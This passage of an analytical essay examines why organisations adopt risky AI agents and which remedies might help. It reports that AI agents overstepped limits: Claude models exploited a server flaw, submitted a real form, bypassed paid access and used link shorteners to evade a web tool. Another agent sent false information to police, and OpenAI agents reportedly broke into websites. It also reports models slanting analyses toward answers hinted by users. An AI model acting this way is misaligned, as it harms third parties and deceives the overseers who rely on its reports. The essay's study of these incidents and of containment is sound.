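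There is also a 99% chance that five years will pass without a disaster. By then the company's managers will have an excellent record, and its competitors will have good reason to copy them. Organisations learned to put fixed steps around today's agents from frequent failures that did little damage, and they can't learn in the same way from a rare disaster.

The argument would be weaker if more capable systems were also more reliable. In the Princeton tests, more capable models broke fewer rules, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) examines another part of the problem, whether a model sticks to the evidence when someone hints at the answer they want.

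Researchers gave 14 models invented data on the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. Because they had created the data, they knew the merger's true effect. They compared each model's conclusions under neutral instructions with its conclusions when the instructions contained irrelevant cues about the desired result. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most likely to change their conclusions in response to the cues.

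Allen and Peterson had thought the opposite result possible, since a better analyst should be better at ignoring irrelevant information. One explanation for their result is that a more capable model can find a wider range of defensible ways to analyse the data, and so has more chances to choose one that produces the desired answer. Training may make this worse by rewarding models for answers that people like.

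The study used a single simulated task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, it could make career motives more harmful. A manager whose reputation depends on a new AI system might mention that they hope for good news when asking a language model to evaluate the system's results, and get a more favourable report than the data justify.

### How AI developers behaved in autumn 2026

Developers know more about the faults of their systems than their customers do, so if knowing about faults is enough to produce restraint, developers should be among the first to show it. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own conduct, though it also uses these reports to present itself as responsible.

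Anthropic had security incidents in its evaluations during the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company responded in August. Among other changes, it built a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

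In October, the company disclosed more problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

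Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the summer's incidents. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that one agent sent the Philadelphia police false information about a killing. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government.

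Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Сизов, the company said it would keep access off until it was confident it could monitor and control its agents. This was real restraint, because it made the tests less realistic. But internal tests bring in no revenue, so the decision doesn't show that the company would restrict a profitable product as readily.

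The delay in discovering the behaviour matters more for the argument about control. Anthropic found these cases during a review that began in July, not as they happened. An ordinary business that uses agents has far fewer specialists to look for such behaviour and may never find it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

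The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
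| The same wait, but for 60–90 days | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all the figures are highly uncertain. The estimate also assumes the 14-day wait would stay in force as AI research becomes automated, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

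Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay. It could make Anthropic lose its lead and still hardly change when dangerous systems appear. This is a problem for voluntary restraint, because a company can give up a lot and make everyone else only slightly safer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that responsible companies can also influence their rivals. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This kind of imitation could make AI safer. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top" but acknowledges that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

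Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland prefers to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Both proposals depend on coordination that a single company can't provide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

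Hendrycks writes that some influential people in technology believe AI should eventually take over from humans. He quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argues that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this is acceptable. Hendrycks finds such views "deeply alarming" and thinks many people who hold them confuse evolution with progress.

Organisations can give up control one task at a time. An airline might let a model answer questions about refunds, then approve refunds, and later decide the refund policy. Each step would look like giving the model one more task, and nobody at the airline would have to believe that AI should govern anything.

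### Remedies for each cause

Liability and insurance are the most direct remedies when an organisation adopts a risky system because other people bear the harm. Existing rules leave many people uncompensated for small errors, and a regulator could reduce that problem by claiming for all the affected customers at once. Liability is less effective for disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. In the invented example above, insurance for the full $1 billion would cost at least $2 million a year, twice what the agent earns, so a company that had to buy it would not use the agent.

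But an insurer would first have to estimate that 0.2% chance, and a new kind of system has no long record of accidents. Some insurers already want to exclude AI from their policies. If the law required cover and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. That might be right for the most dangerous systems, but it would be excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

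Incident reporting is a better remedy for imitation, at least when companies copy one another because they can see choices but not results. Amodei proposes requiring developers to disclose serious incidents publicly, and Lifland agrees. Such reports would need to include how often people used the system, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks are much worse than ten in 10 million. The law would also have to require companies to look for incidents, because otherwise the companies that looked hardest would have the worst records.

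Full disclosure isn't always safe. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. A regulator could receive the full report and publish a shorter one. Reports would do less to restrain organisations that adopt AI to look modern, because they don't base that choice on evidence.

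When managers gain from launching a new system whether or not it helps customers, the organisation can require a test against the existing system before buying the new one. It should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and the people who grade the answers should have no stake in the project. If the new system is an agent, the test should cover its actions as well as its answers. The organisation should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

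Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators" applies a similar idea to AI developers. These independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a company's safety practices work as the company describes. They would depend less on the success of the next model than the company's managers do. However, neither procurement tests nor evaluators can be expected to find every rare failure.

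A right to keep an older version would limit suppliers' power over their customers. A supplier might have to keep a product running until customers had time to test its replacement, or let them export their rules and run them elsewhere. This would be fairly simple for rule-based systems, since the customer mostly needs its stored answers and the conditions for using them. It would be expensive for language models, because the supplier would have to keep old models on its servers. The right would also need a safety exception so that a supplier could withdraw a model with a dangerous fault.

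Requiring systems to meet a reliability standard before deployment works whatever the motive for adopting them, because a system that doesn't meet the standard can't go into use. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test the most advanced models, and governments to be able to block those that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputes over how to use this power but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

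Nobody can verify a very strict threshold by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 requests, an organisation needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that directly would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Aviation therefore also relies on design rules, including a requirement that flight-critical software run deterministically.

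A language model can't easily meet such a requirement, but the software around it can limit what it can do. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete the records, whatever its error rate. Claude's use of link shorteners to get around its web tool shows that developers need to test these limits too, preferably before they give the agent access to anything it could damage.
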